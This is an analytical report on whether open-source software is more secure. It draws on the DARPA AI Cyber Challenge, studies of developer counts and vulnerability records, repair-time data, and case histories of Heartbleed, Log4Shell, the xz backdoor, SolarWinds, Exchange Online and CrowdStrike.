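The AI Cyber Challenge provided some evidence about what happens when attention becomes abundant. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the two-year competition, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for vulnerabilities in open-source software and writing patches for them without human help. The systems combined large language models with conventional tools, mainly fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it crash. The targets included widely used projects such as curl and Wireshark, and the organizers had planted most of the flaws by hand.

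Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, of which DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 of these in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a "task" was any successful submission, whether proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report or a bundle of these. The seven systems often submitted the same flaws, and together they found 79 different ones for a total of $359,000, or about $4,500 each, including patches. That excludes the two years of work spent building the systems, but it is still cheap compared with the larger rewards that companies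 pay for reports of serious flaws.

The competition also tested whether more teams find more flaws. By the winning team's own account in *ATLANTIS* (2025), its system found 43 of the planted flaws and produced 31 correct patches. The other six teams together added 11 discoveries and 12 patches. Some of that gain came from redundancy and had little to do with differences in how the teams searched. For example, the winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project, and three of its rivals had severe breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running.

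The planted flaws were also easier to find than the headline suggests. In a laboratory, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing and no language model. The language models helped most where the organizers had told the systems which lines had just changed, and where an attack needed input in a complicated format that random variation would almost never produce.

Patches were a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler AI patching tools, one of them Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the demonstration attack and passed the automatic tests, but experts who read them judged 20 to be wrong. The other tool did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some patches ended an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Others stopped the crash but changed the program's behavior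 in ways its tests did not cover. The more accurate competition systems still got 16 to 21 percent wrong.

Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them took a person-week of expert time. The models were from 2025, and today's would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to identify the bad patches. In Varian's terms, AI has cut the cost of total effort, but judging a subtle change still depends on the best reviewer available.

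### What short tasks leave out

In all these experiments, the people who read the code were assigned to do so, so the results can't show whether people read public code without being asked. The experiments also can't test the volunteer's dilemma, because each participant knew whose job the review was.

The reviewers also did not know the code and had only one sitting to review it. A maintainer may know a program thoroughly and return to it hundreds of times, and Braz and colleagues concede that people probably pay closer attention to their own projects. The low detection rates may therefore underestimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch in a well-staffed project, though they overestimate it for an abandoned one, where nobody reads the code.

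The small size of the programs limits the 1986 experiment more than the use of students does. The most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The students' programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, while Wireshark alone has 4.9 million, and Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems arise where components connect. The AI Cyber Challenge used full-sized projects, but mostly with new flaws that the organizers wrote for it, so it provides little evidence about why real flaws survive for years.

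The long timescale of open-source development is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The students worked for one academic term and the reviewers for a single session, which is too short for a maintainer to burn out or for a newcomer to earn a project's trust in order to abuse it.

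## Statistical studies of vulnerabilities

The version history of an open-source project shows who changed each file and when, often over many years. Public databases list reported vulnerabilities. Researchers can combine the two to study whether code that many people work on is safer, and whether open products have a better security record than closed ones. But developers aren't assigned to files at random, so researchers also have to rule out other explanations for the patterns they find.

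### Files that many people change

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University tested Linus's law in 2009 on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They counted how many developers had changed each file before the release and noted which files later needed a vulnerability fix. Files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as the others. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (Millar, 2022) concludes from this that open source's collaborative nature itself creates vulnerabilities.

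Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* gives slightly later figures for the same kernel, in which 44.4 percent of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, against 2.9 percent of the rest. But only about 60 of the 10,454 files had that many developers, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

In 2010 Meneely and Williams added two smaller projects, the programming language PHP and the network analyzer Wireshark. Across the three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were four times as likely to be vulnerable, according to lecture slides by Williams (2020).

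| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per file, vulnerable / other | 5.0 / 2.2 | 6 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| Average changes per file, vulnerable / other | 14.2 / 4.0 | 18 / 2 | 13 / 4 |

The simplest explanation is that files that need many changes usually attract many developers, and every change is another opportunity to make a mistake. The last two rows support this, since the vulnerable files stand out more for their number of changes than for their number of developers. A cutoff of 33 changes also picks out vulnerable files about as well as a cutoff based on developers. In PHP, 47 percent of the files above it were vulnerable, compared with 42 percent of the files with nine or more developers.

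Meneely also considers a causal explanation, which he calls unfocused contribution. Developers who spread their work over many files may not know any of them well enough to notice a security problem. He measured this with a score that rises when the people who change a file also change many others. In Linux, the score averaged 12,673 for vulnerable files and 3,602 for the rest. But it also rises with the number of developers on the file, so it cannot cleanly separate unfocused work from the number of people involved.

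If unfocused work causes flaws, a project should limit who may change its sensitive files. But if busyness explains the pattern, such a limit would achieve little and might drive away useful reviewers.

A third possibility is that people found more of the flaws in these files because more people were looking. Meneely calls the remaining files "neutral" because they may contain flaws that nobody has found. He counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it, so the later reports cannot have attracted those developers. But a file important enough to attract many developers before the release probably attracted more bug hunters afterwards.

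A later study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, dealt with one of these problems. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) found that files with more reviewers were more often vulnerable, even after accounting for file size, while files whose reviewers had experience of fixing vulnerabilities were less often vulnerable. This agrees with the review experiments, where looking for the right thing mattered more than the number of people looking. The finding about reviewer numbers may also mean that Chromium's developers asked for extra reviewers when a change looked risky.

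The same pattern appears across whole projects. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, studied 175 code repositories behind packages on Maven, the main registry for Java. They compared 456 records of projects that had a vulnerability with 10,675 records of projects that did not. When one record is drawn at random from each group, the vulnerable project has more participants about 83 percent of the time. The vulnerable projects also tended to spread their work over more people. But they scored higher on all 17 measures in the study, including stars (a sign of popularity on GitHub) and lines of code added. Larger projects tend to score higher on such measures, and Yang-Smith and Abdellatif warn that size may explain the result.

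These studies undermine the assumption that a long list of contributors is a sign of security. They don't refute Linus's law, because the version history records only the people who changed the code. Someone who reads a file, finds a flaw and reports it may not appear in it.

### Open and closed packages

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open packages with nine closed ones. He chose widely used products that did similar jobs, and looked up every vulnerability published for them up to January 2009. He then searched vendors' websites and other databases for patches. Four of the product types allow a direct comparison:

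| Type | Closed package | Published flaws | No patch found | Open package | Published flaws | No patch found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 66% | Firefox 2 | 167 | 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 65% | Thunderbird 1 | 110 | 5% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 83 | 48% | Apache 2 | 80 | 26% |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003 | 99 | 4% | OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 21% |

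Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. Firefox looks worse by the number of published flaws, with more than twice as many as Internet Explorer, but better by the share left unpatched, which was a third as large.

Across all 17 packages, the median share of flaws without a patch was 17.6 percent for open software and 30.4 percent for closed. The closed packages varied far more, from 4 to 66 percent. Published flaws in open packages had a lower median severity score, 5.7 out of 10 against 6.8, and the share of highly severe flaws also differed. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06, respectively). Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open, although open development seemed to prevent extremely bad patching.

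The conclusion about vendors is well supported, since Microsoft alone accounts for both the best and the worst patching in the table. Finding no significant differences is much weaker evidence that open and closed software are equally secure, because a test on only 17 packages would miss smaller differences. Six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, so the study largely compares Microsoft in 2009 with a few open projects. Microsoft also tended to patch severe flaws first, so the share left unpatched exaggerates the danger to its users.

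Schryen also compared open-source packages that accepted code from any volunteer with those that a small group controlled. He saw no difference in how their published flaws accumulated over time. This is one of the few studies that directly compare projects by how widely they share authority, but it covers only three packages open to any volunteer and five controlled by a small group.

### Flaws found and flaws present

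A simplified formula shows why counts of published flaws can mislead:

published flaws = flaws introduced × share found × share of those published

Suppose two projects write programs of the same size. Project A's developers introduce 80 vulnerabilities, and its reviewers search carefully, fix 60 of them and publish a CVE for each. Project B's developers introduce 120, but few people look for them, so the project finds and fixes only 20, also publishing a CVE for each. Project A has three times as many CVEs as project B, but only 20 remaining vulnerabilities compared with B's 100. If B's maintainers had fixed half of those 20 without publishing them, A would have six times as many CVEs as B, even though the code in both projects would be the same.

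The share of vulnerabilities that is published varies widely between projects. Wang and Nagappan (2019), in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Developer Networks in Security Development*, cite earlier research that about 53 percent of vulnerabilities in open-source libraries never get a CVE. They also searched the version histories of nine projects for changes whose descriptions suggested a security fix. GCC, a program that turns source code into working software, had 6 CVEs and 575 such changes, while PHP had 588 CVEs and 979 changes. PHP therefore appears to have about 100 times as many vulnerabilities as GCC by the first count, but less than twice as many by the second. The keyword search will also catch some changes unrelated to security, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

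The number of reported vulnerabilities in a single project can rise without a matching decline in the quality of its code. Linux's developers gained the right to issue their own CVEs in 2024, and the yearly number then rose about tenfold, according to *From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026). OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, also reported more flaws after it received more funding.

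*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025), a study of PHP packages, concludes that vulnerability records can support a claim that software is insecure but cannot prove that it is secure.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain undetected by having two teams search the same program separately. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, with six in common. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both teams tend to find the easy flaws, as Knight and Leveson's results suggest they might, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

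The rate at which different people find the same flaw in practice is also evidence of whether flaws are sparse or dense, but two early studies disagreed about that rate. Eric Rescorla put the chance of rediscovery close to zero. Ozment (2005) found that people tended to rediscover flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code.

The gap between flaws found and flaws present affects the six measures of robustness differently. Because of this gap, CVE counts cannot measure how many flaws are introduced. The record of malicious changes has the same weakness, because it omits any that nobody has noticed. Time to fix, time to installation, and the spread of damage from a known failure largely avoid the problem, because they concern flaws already found. The gap causes the most difficulty for measuring time to discovery.

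### How long flaws stay hidden

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. They found that 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported in that period had been in the code since before the first version they studied. It took at least 2.6 years for half of these old flaws to be reported. The figure is a minimum because they counted from that first version, even if the flaw was older.

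Schryen writes that this lifetime "seems to refute Raymond's argument". It does show that a public, carefully audited system can keep serious flaws for years, but Linus's law is a comparative claim, and there was no closed-source version of OpenBSD to compare it with. Ozment and Schechter also found that reports of the old flaws became less frequent over time, as expected if developers were slowly using up a limited supply. In 12 of Schryen's 17 packages, by contrast, published flaws accumulated at a steady rate. Anderson's formula predicts a decline if monthly testing stays constant. A steady rate could mean that the supply of flaws was too large to run down noticeably, or that more people were searching each year.

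In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) estimated how long vulnerabilities lasted in several large open-source projects by tracing the lines that each fix touched back to the dates when developers wrote them. The method is unreliable for a single flaw but works reasonably well for an average over many. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL.

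The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's chance of being found in the coming year does not depend on its age. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance is about 22 percent, and half the flaws are found within 2.8 years.

The difference between Chromium and OpenSSL fits the idea that attention shortens the lifetimes of flaws, since Google pays many people to look for them in Chromium. But OpenSSL is also about ten years older, so its flaws can be older too. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed rose from year to year, partly because the code was aging.

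Lifetime statistics also leave out undiscovered flaws. Suppose project A's 60 known flaws had an average lifetime of two years. A new tool then finds the remaining 20, all ten years old, and developers fix them. The average lifetime doubles to four years, even though the project now has no vulnerabilities left. A long average may reflect past neglect or a recent cleanup, so researchers need to know how the search for flaws changed before they can interpret the average.

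### Time to fix and time to installation

Comparisons of repair times are most informative when the same people report flaws to every vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, comes close to this. It normally gives each vendor 90 days before it publishes the details. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers the flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021:

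| Vendor | Flaws | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 44 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 |

Linux fixed the flaws that Project Zero reported more than three times as fast as Microsoft did. This is the best statistical evidence that open projects can fix flaws quickly, and it does not depend on how many flaws each product contains. But some of the samples are tiny, Project Zero belongs to one of the vendors, and its deadline puts pressure on all of them. A Linux fix also becomes public before the distributions deliver it, as happened with Copy Fail, while Microsoft usually publishes a fix when customers can install it.

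Project Zero's figures show that browsers with public code can differ widely in how long users wait for a published fix. Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to publish a fix, Firefox's took 17, and those of WebKit, the core of Apple's Safari, took 12. Users then waited another 25 days for Chrome, 21 for Firefox and 61 for Safari's WebKit. Because the code was public in all three cases, the difference must come from something else, such as the company's release schedule.

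Developers handle ordinary bug reports more slowly. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 Linux bugs that developers had fixed after reports from syzbot, a Google system that continuously tests the kernel. The median time from first crash to confirmed fix was 35 days, the average was 138 days, and 13 percent of the bugs took more than a year. Many of these bugs are not vulnerabilities, and the figures exclude bugs that are still open.

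For about half of the bugs, the researchers could break the delay down further. On average, 51 percent of it came before anyone posted a patch, 15 percent during revision and review, and 35 percent after the fix had gone in, while syzbot confirmed that the crash had stopped. That last portion depends more on syzbot than on the developers. Even so, the typical time to fix has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019, although bug-finding tools have improved a great deal.

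The median delay also varied widely within the kernel, from six days in one component to 212 in another. Bai and colleagues observe that the fast components tend to have a single responsive maintainer or need only self-contained fixes. They also cite research on the kernel in which adding maintainers increased the amount of work done, but less than proportionally. Both observations fit the volunteer's dilemma. But the slow components include some of the hardest code to fix correctly, so the number of maintainers may not be the cause of the delays.

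Dates in the CVE record are a poor substitute for this kind of tracking. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif found that 81.6 percent of 3,362 Maven vulnerabilities had a patch before the CVE was published. Another 12.8 percent were patched afterwards and 5.6 percent had no patch, though one passage of the paper swaps these two figures. The early patches came out more than two years before the CVE on average. Much of that gap may exist because people catalogued old flaws long after they were fixed, and the data do not show when the maintainers first learned of each flaw.

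The Maven data are more useful for studying how fixes spread. A fix in one package protects users of a dependent package only after that package's maintainers adopt it. In 63 percent of cases, the fix was available before the flaw became public, but maintainers adopted it only afterwards, with a median delay of 151 days. In another 33 percent, they had adopted the fix before the flaw became public. Adoption was slowest, at a median of 249 days, in the 4.5 percent of cases where the flaw became public before any fix existed.

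## Case histories of open and closed failures

The Maven data show how slowly fixes spread, but not why a flaw goes unnoticed for years or how it is eventually discovered. Six well-documented failures help answer those questions. Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor occurred in open-source projects. The other three occurred at SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, companies that controlled their own code and updates.

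### Heartbleed (2014)

The OpenSSL library encrypts traffic for websites, email and much else. In December 2011 it gained a feature called Heartbeat, which lets either end of an encrypted connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message with a number giving its length, and the other sends the same message back.

The code that built the reply never compared that number with the size of the message that had arrived. An attacker could send an almost empty message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. Repeating the request could yield passwords and sometimes the private key that proves a website's identity. Ericson (2026), in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, reproduces the missing check:

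```
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

Here "payload" is the length the sender gave. The message also needs one byte for its type, two for the length itself and at least 16 for padding. A one-byte message with the minimum padding therefore takes up 20 bytes. If the sender gives its length as 65,535, the total comes to 65,554 bytes. Only 20 arrived, so the server now discards the message.

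An unpaid volunteer, then a graduate student in Germany, wrote the code that caused Heartbleed, and a British consultant approved it (Schneier, 2014, *The Human Side of Heartbleed*). OpenSSL released the code in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on 2 April, or 3 April according to its own website, *The Heartbleed Bug*. Two discoveries within two weeks suggest that the flaw was not especially hard to find once people looked in the right place. Mehta's method required visible source code, but Codenomicon was improving a tool that tests running systems from outside, and such a tool could have found the same mistake in a closed product.

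Many companies already used software that searches code for this well-known type of flaw. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, found only one code-checking tool that would have caught Heartbleed without special configuration, because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for the others. Ordinary tests missed it too, since most check what a program does with correct input. Tools that measure how much of a program the tests cover could not help either, because they cannot show that a check is missing. The consultant who approved the change had to notice a missing check, the same task that Braz and colleagues set their participants, and as the only reviewer was quite likely to miss it.

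OpenSSL could not afford many more reviewers. OpenForum Europe counts a team of 11, ten of them volunteers. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, writes that nobody worked on it full-time, while Wheeler and Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation say one person did. Almost 1,500 reported issues were unanswered.

The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. acmqueue calculated that this would buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also sold support and consulting, so donations were not its whole budget, though they are often quoted as if they were. Its total income stayed below $1 million a year. The support and consulting work served paying customers, and Marquess wanted at least six full-time developers who would not have to seek it. He told Communications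 of the ACM that the saying about many eyes was valid, but "the key part of that is 'enough eyes'". Thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, and according to Schneier none took the time to review the code after its release. In the week after disclosure, the foundation received about 200 donations totaling $9,000, according to a post by Marquess quoted in *economics of free software* (2014).

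Google patched its own servers on the day Mehta found the flaw but did not tell OpenSSL until 1 April, after the network company Cloudflare had also patched. Visible code let well-informed users protect themselves early while everyone else remained exposed. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April. Red Hat and Debian had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu and Cisco had none.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that between 24 and 55 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at first. The top 100 sites had all patched within 48 hours. Among the top million, 11 percent of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3 percent after almost two months. Patching did not protect keys that had already been stolen, so sites also needed new certificates, the files used to verify their identity. Only a tenth of the sites still vulnerable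 after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

Some of the delay occurred because nobody told the owners their servers were vulnerable. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers in two waves, so they could compare operators they had notified with those they had not. Notification increased patching by 47 percent. No one was responsible for sending such warnings, just as no one was responsible for alerting the Linux distributions to Copy Fail.

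Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks in traffic recorded before the disclosure, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources. Microsoft's web server was not vulnerable because it did not use OpenSSL, which gives some support to the case for diversity.

### Log4Shell (2021)

Log4j is a Java library that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit with established procedures for vetting, testing and approving code. In July 2013 someone outside the team asked for a new feature and supplied the code for it. The team reviewed the code and accepted it a day later.

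Log4j had a feature that let it look up information on other computers. Programs often log text that strangers type, such as a username, and Log4j searched that text for lookup instructions. A stranger could type an instruction pointing to a computer they controlled, and the server would download a program from there and run it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

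The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up this panel of officials and industry experts to investigate major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board found that a talk at a 2016 security conference had shown how attackers could run code through this type of lookup. The technique and the vulnerable code were then both public for five years before anyone reported the connection. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Apache's developers said that automated security testing would have missed it. In Varian's terms this was a best-effort problem, because finding the flaw required one qualified reviewer, which sound procedures did not provide.

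An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after the faulty code was added to Log4j. Apache thought secret coordination was impractical because so many people used the software. Its developers discussed the fix in public from 29 November, added it to the code on 5 December and published a test release the next day, without a security warning. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted about the flaw on the social network WeChat. The post analyzed the test release, so the Board suspected that someone had worked out the flaw from the fix, though it could not confirm this. Apache rushed out the official version on 10 December.

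That was 16 days after the report, faster than Linux's average of 25 days in the Project Zero data. A company could have kept its fix private until release, but it would not have gained much time afterwards. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that attackers once worked out how to exploit flaws in VMware's commercial products within 48 hours of an update.

Installing the fix was much harder than writing it. Apache had no list of users, and many organizations did not know they had Log4j, because it came inside other products. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Researchers found four more flaws before the end of December, so many organizations had to update again. Customers of closed products that contained Log4j often had to wait for the vendor, since they could not replace the library themselves.

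The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, although it warned that records were poor. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also thought the flaw would have required the same response if someone had found it earlier, once Log4j was in circulation. More reviewers might have prevented Log4Shell in 2013, but they would have done little to help the cleanup, which depended on who controlled the copies and whether anyone knew where they were.

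### The xz backdoor (2024)

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were honest mistakes, but the attack on XZ Utils was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools used by nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its exhausted maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it unpaid and largely alone since 2009.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless patch in October 2021. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public messages and code. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although the maintainer, Lasse Collin, had already accepted four of them. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version was still maintained.

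Collin apologized for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Kumar replied that Collin was choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". The email addresses behind the complaints appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the complaints probably came from fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control.

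Jia Tan earned the promotion by doing useful work, which looked to Collin like the help he needed. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 changes to the project and found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, and that only eight changes were malicious. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and soon afterwards was publishing releases and receiving the bug reports from Google's automated testing service.

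Jia Tan began the attack itself in February 2024 by hiding a harmful program in files for testing how xz handles damaged data. A compression project needs such files, and people cannot check them by reading. Jia Tan left the script that unpacked the program out of the public code repository, where reviewers would normally look, and added it only to the release files, from which distributions build their packages. The script ran only during builds of Debian- or Red Hat-style packages for a common type of processor.

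The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and others had modified it to work with systemd, a component that used xz. The backdoor exploited that connection to let anyone with the attackers' private key run commands on a server without logging in. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not made the modification, so the attack on OpenSSH did not work there.

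Andres Freund, a Microsoft employee who works on the PostgreSQL database, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. A memory-checking tool had also been reporting strange errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes tracing both symptoms to xz and says he is not a security researcher. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March and the public the next day.

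When Freund reported the backdoor, the first release containing it had been out for 33 days. That release had mostly reached test versions of the distributions, and Debian went back to an older version on the day of his report. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. Collin still had to check almost three years of Jia Tan's work.

Advocates of openness can point out that Freund needed nobody's permission to follow the delay from one program into another, compare the release files with the repository and publish evidence that others could verify. Other people were also close to discovering or blocking the attack. Red Hat's testers had seen the memory errors on 4 March. In late February an unrelated developer had proposed that systemd stop loading xz, which would apparently have defeated the attack. Cox mentions speculation that this proposal made the attackers hurry.

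The discovery was arguably lucky because none of these people were looking for a backdoor, and Przymus and Durieux call it "a stroke of luck". Freund noticed the backdoor because the attackers' code was slow, and better code might not have attracted his attention. When the memory errors first appeared, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, quietly changed the backdoor to stop them and issued a new release.

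In the xz case, public code made it easy to follow up a suspicion, but nobody had become suspicious by reading it. A customer who noticed the same half-second delay in a closed product could have reported it, but would have depended on the vendor to take it seriously. Dispersed authority probably helped more than public code did. Each distribution decides when a new release is ready for its ordinary users, and that wait gave Freund time to find the backdoor before most servers had it.

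Authority within the project was hardly dispersed. Adding a second maintainer, the obvious remedy for a tired one, gave the attackers access because Jia Tan could publish a release without Collin's approval. The project still had a weakest-link problem with two maintainers, since its security depended on the less trustworthy one.

### SolarWinds (2020)

Four years earlier, attackers had used a similar method against the company SolarWinds, which sells Orion, a closed program that organizations use to monitor their networks. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' systems in 2019. They installed software on the machine that built Orion from its source code. During each build, this software swapped in an altered file, then restored the original. SolarWinds' programmers could read their source code and find nothing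 wrong, much as reviewers could with the xz repository.

SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, starting in March 2020. The company told regulators that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers broke into a much smaller group, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. The first clue was that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. FireEye did not have Orion's source code, so its staff had to reconstruct it from the finished program. Chance also played a part in this discovery, which came almost nine months after the first bad update, compared with 33 days for xz. Openness may not explain the whole difference, because the SolarWinds attackers chose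 their victims carefully and their backdoor did not noticeably slow anything down.

Central control helped with the cleanup. SolarWinds knew its customers and could contact them, which Apache could not do after Log4Shell. Within hours of the disclosure, the government ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also took over an internet address that the backdoor contacted, and used that address to switch off many copies of the backdoor.

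### Exchange Online (2023)

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft and the US government link to China began using a stolen signing key to read customers' mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. Microsoft's systems use such keys to create tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, so the group could forge tokens of its own. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Exchange Online accept it for organizations too.

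The intruders accessed the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June because it had paid for detailed activity logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs.

The Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic system to replace them or to warn that a key was too old. The Board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that other cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. In September 2023, Microsoft had also published a probable explanation of the theft, for which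 it had no evidence. It corrected this only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

This case weakens the assumption that revenue and clear responsibility lead to careful maintenance. Microsoft could afford far more security staff than OpenSSL could, but it still left a routine job undone for two years. Publishing the source code might have exposed the second flaw, but not the theft of the key.

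Once Microsoft understood the problem, however, it revoked the key for everyone without customers having to install anything, which no maintainer of Log4j could have done. The same central control had let attackers use one stolen key to access accounts at many unrelated organizations.

### CrowdStrike (2024)

The CrowdStrike outage was a reliability failure with no attacker involved, but it shows how far a mistake can spread through a central update system. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a closed security program that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash brings down the whole machine. The company frequently sends it new rules for recognizing attacks.

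On 19 July 2024, a set of rules required CrowdStrike's Falcon software to examine a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed, which stopped computers from working. CrowdStrike found that the code did not check the list's length. The same basic omission had caused Heartbleed, which leaked secrets.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules after 78 minutes. By then the rules had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed on every restart before they could receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Macs and Linux computers did not receive the rules and kept working.

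CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all its customers at once. It has since introduced staged releases, which start with a small group, and given customers more control over when they accept new rules. These changes provide some of the protection that independent distributions gave xz users, while CrowdStrike keeps control of the code. However, customers in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

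### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Time before discovery | Who found it | How the fix spread | Properties that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Missing length check | 2 years after release | Google and Codenomicon, separately | Each operator patched; 3% of popular encrypted sites had not after almost two months | Too few contributors and little funding, despite visible code |
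| Log4Shell | Unsafe feature from an outside contributor | 8 years after the code went in | Alibaba engineer | Users had to find their own copies | No central control of copies |
| xz | Backdoor by a trusted maintainer | 33 days after release | Freund, of Microsoft | Distributions went back to older versions | Concentrated authority in xz; dispersed authority among distributions |
| SolarWinds | Attackers altered the product while it was being built | Almost 9 months after release | FireEye | Company and government alerted known customers | Code hidden from customers; central updates |
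| Exchange Online | Stolen key and faulty check | About a month after the intrusion began | State Department | Microsoft cancelled the key for everyone | Central control of the service |
| CrowdStrike | Missing length check | At once | Everyone affected | Company withdrew the rules; staff repaired many machines by hand | Central control of copies |

In all five security cases, somebody outside the project or company found the problem. All of them worked for organizations with money, including those who found the flaws in volunteer projects. Companies had not paid for enough review of OpenSSL or Log4j beforehand, but their employees eventually did some of it. Visible source code is only one of several ways to make outside scrutiny possible. Outsiders can also examine a running program or, as the State Department did, a log.

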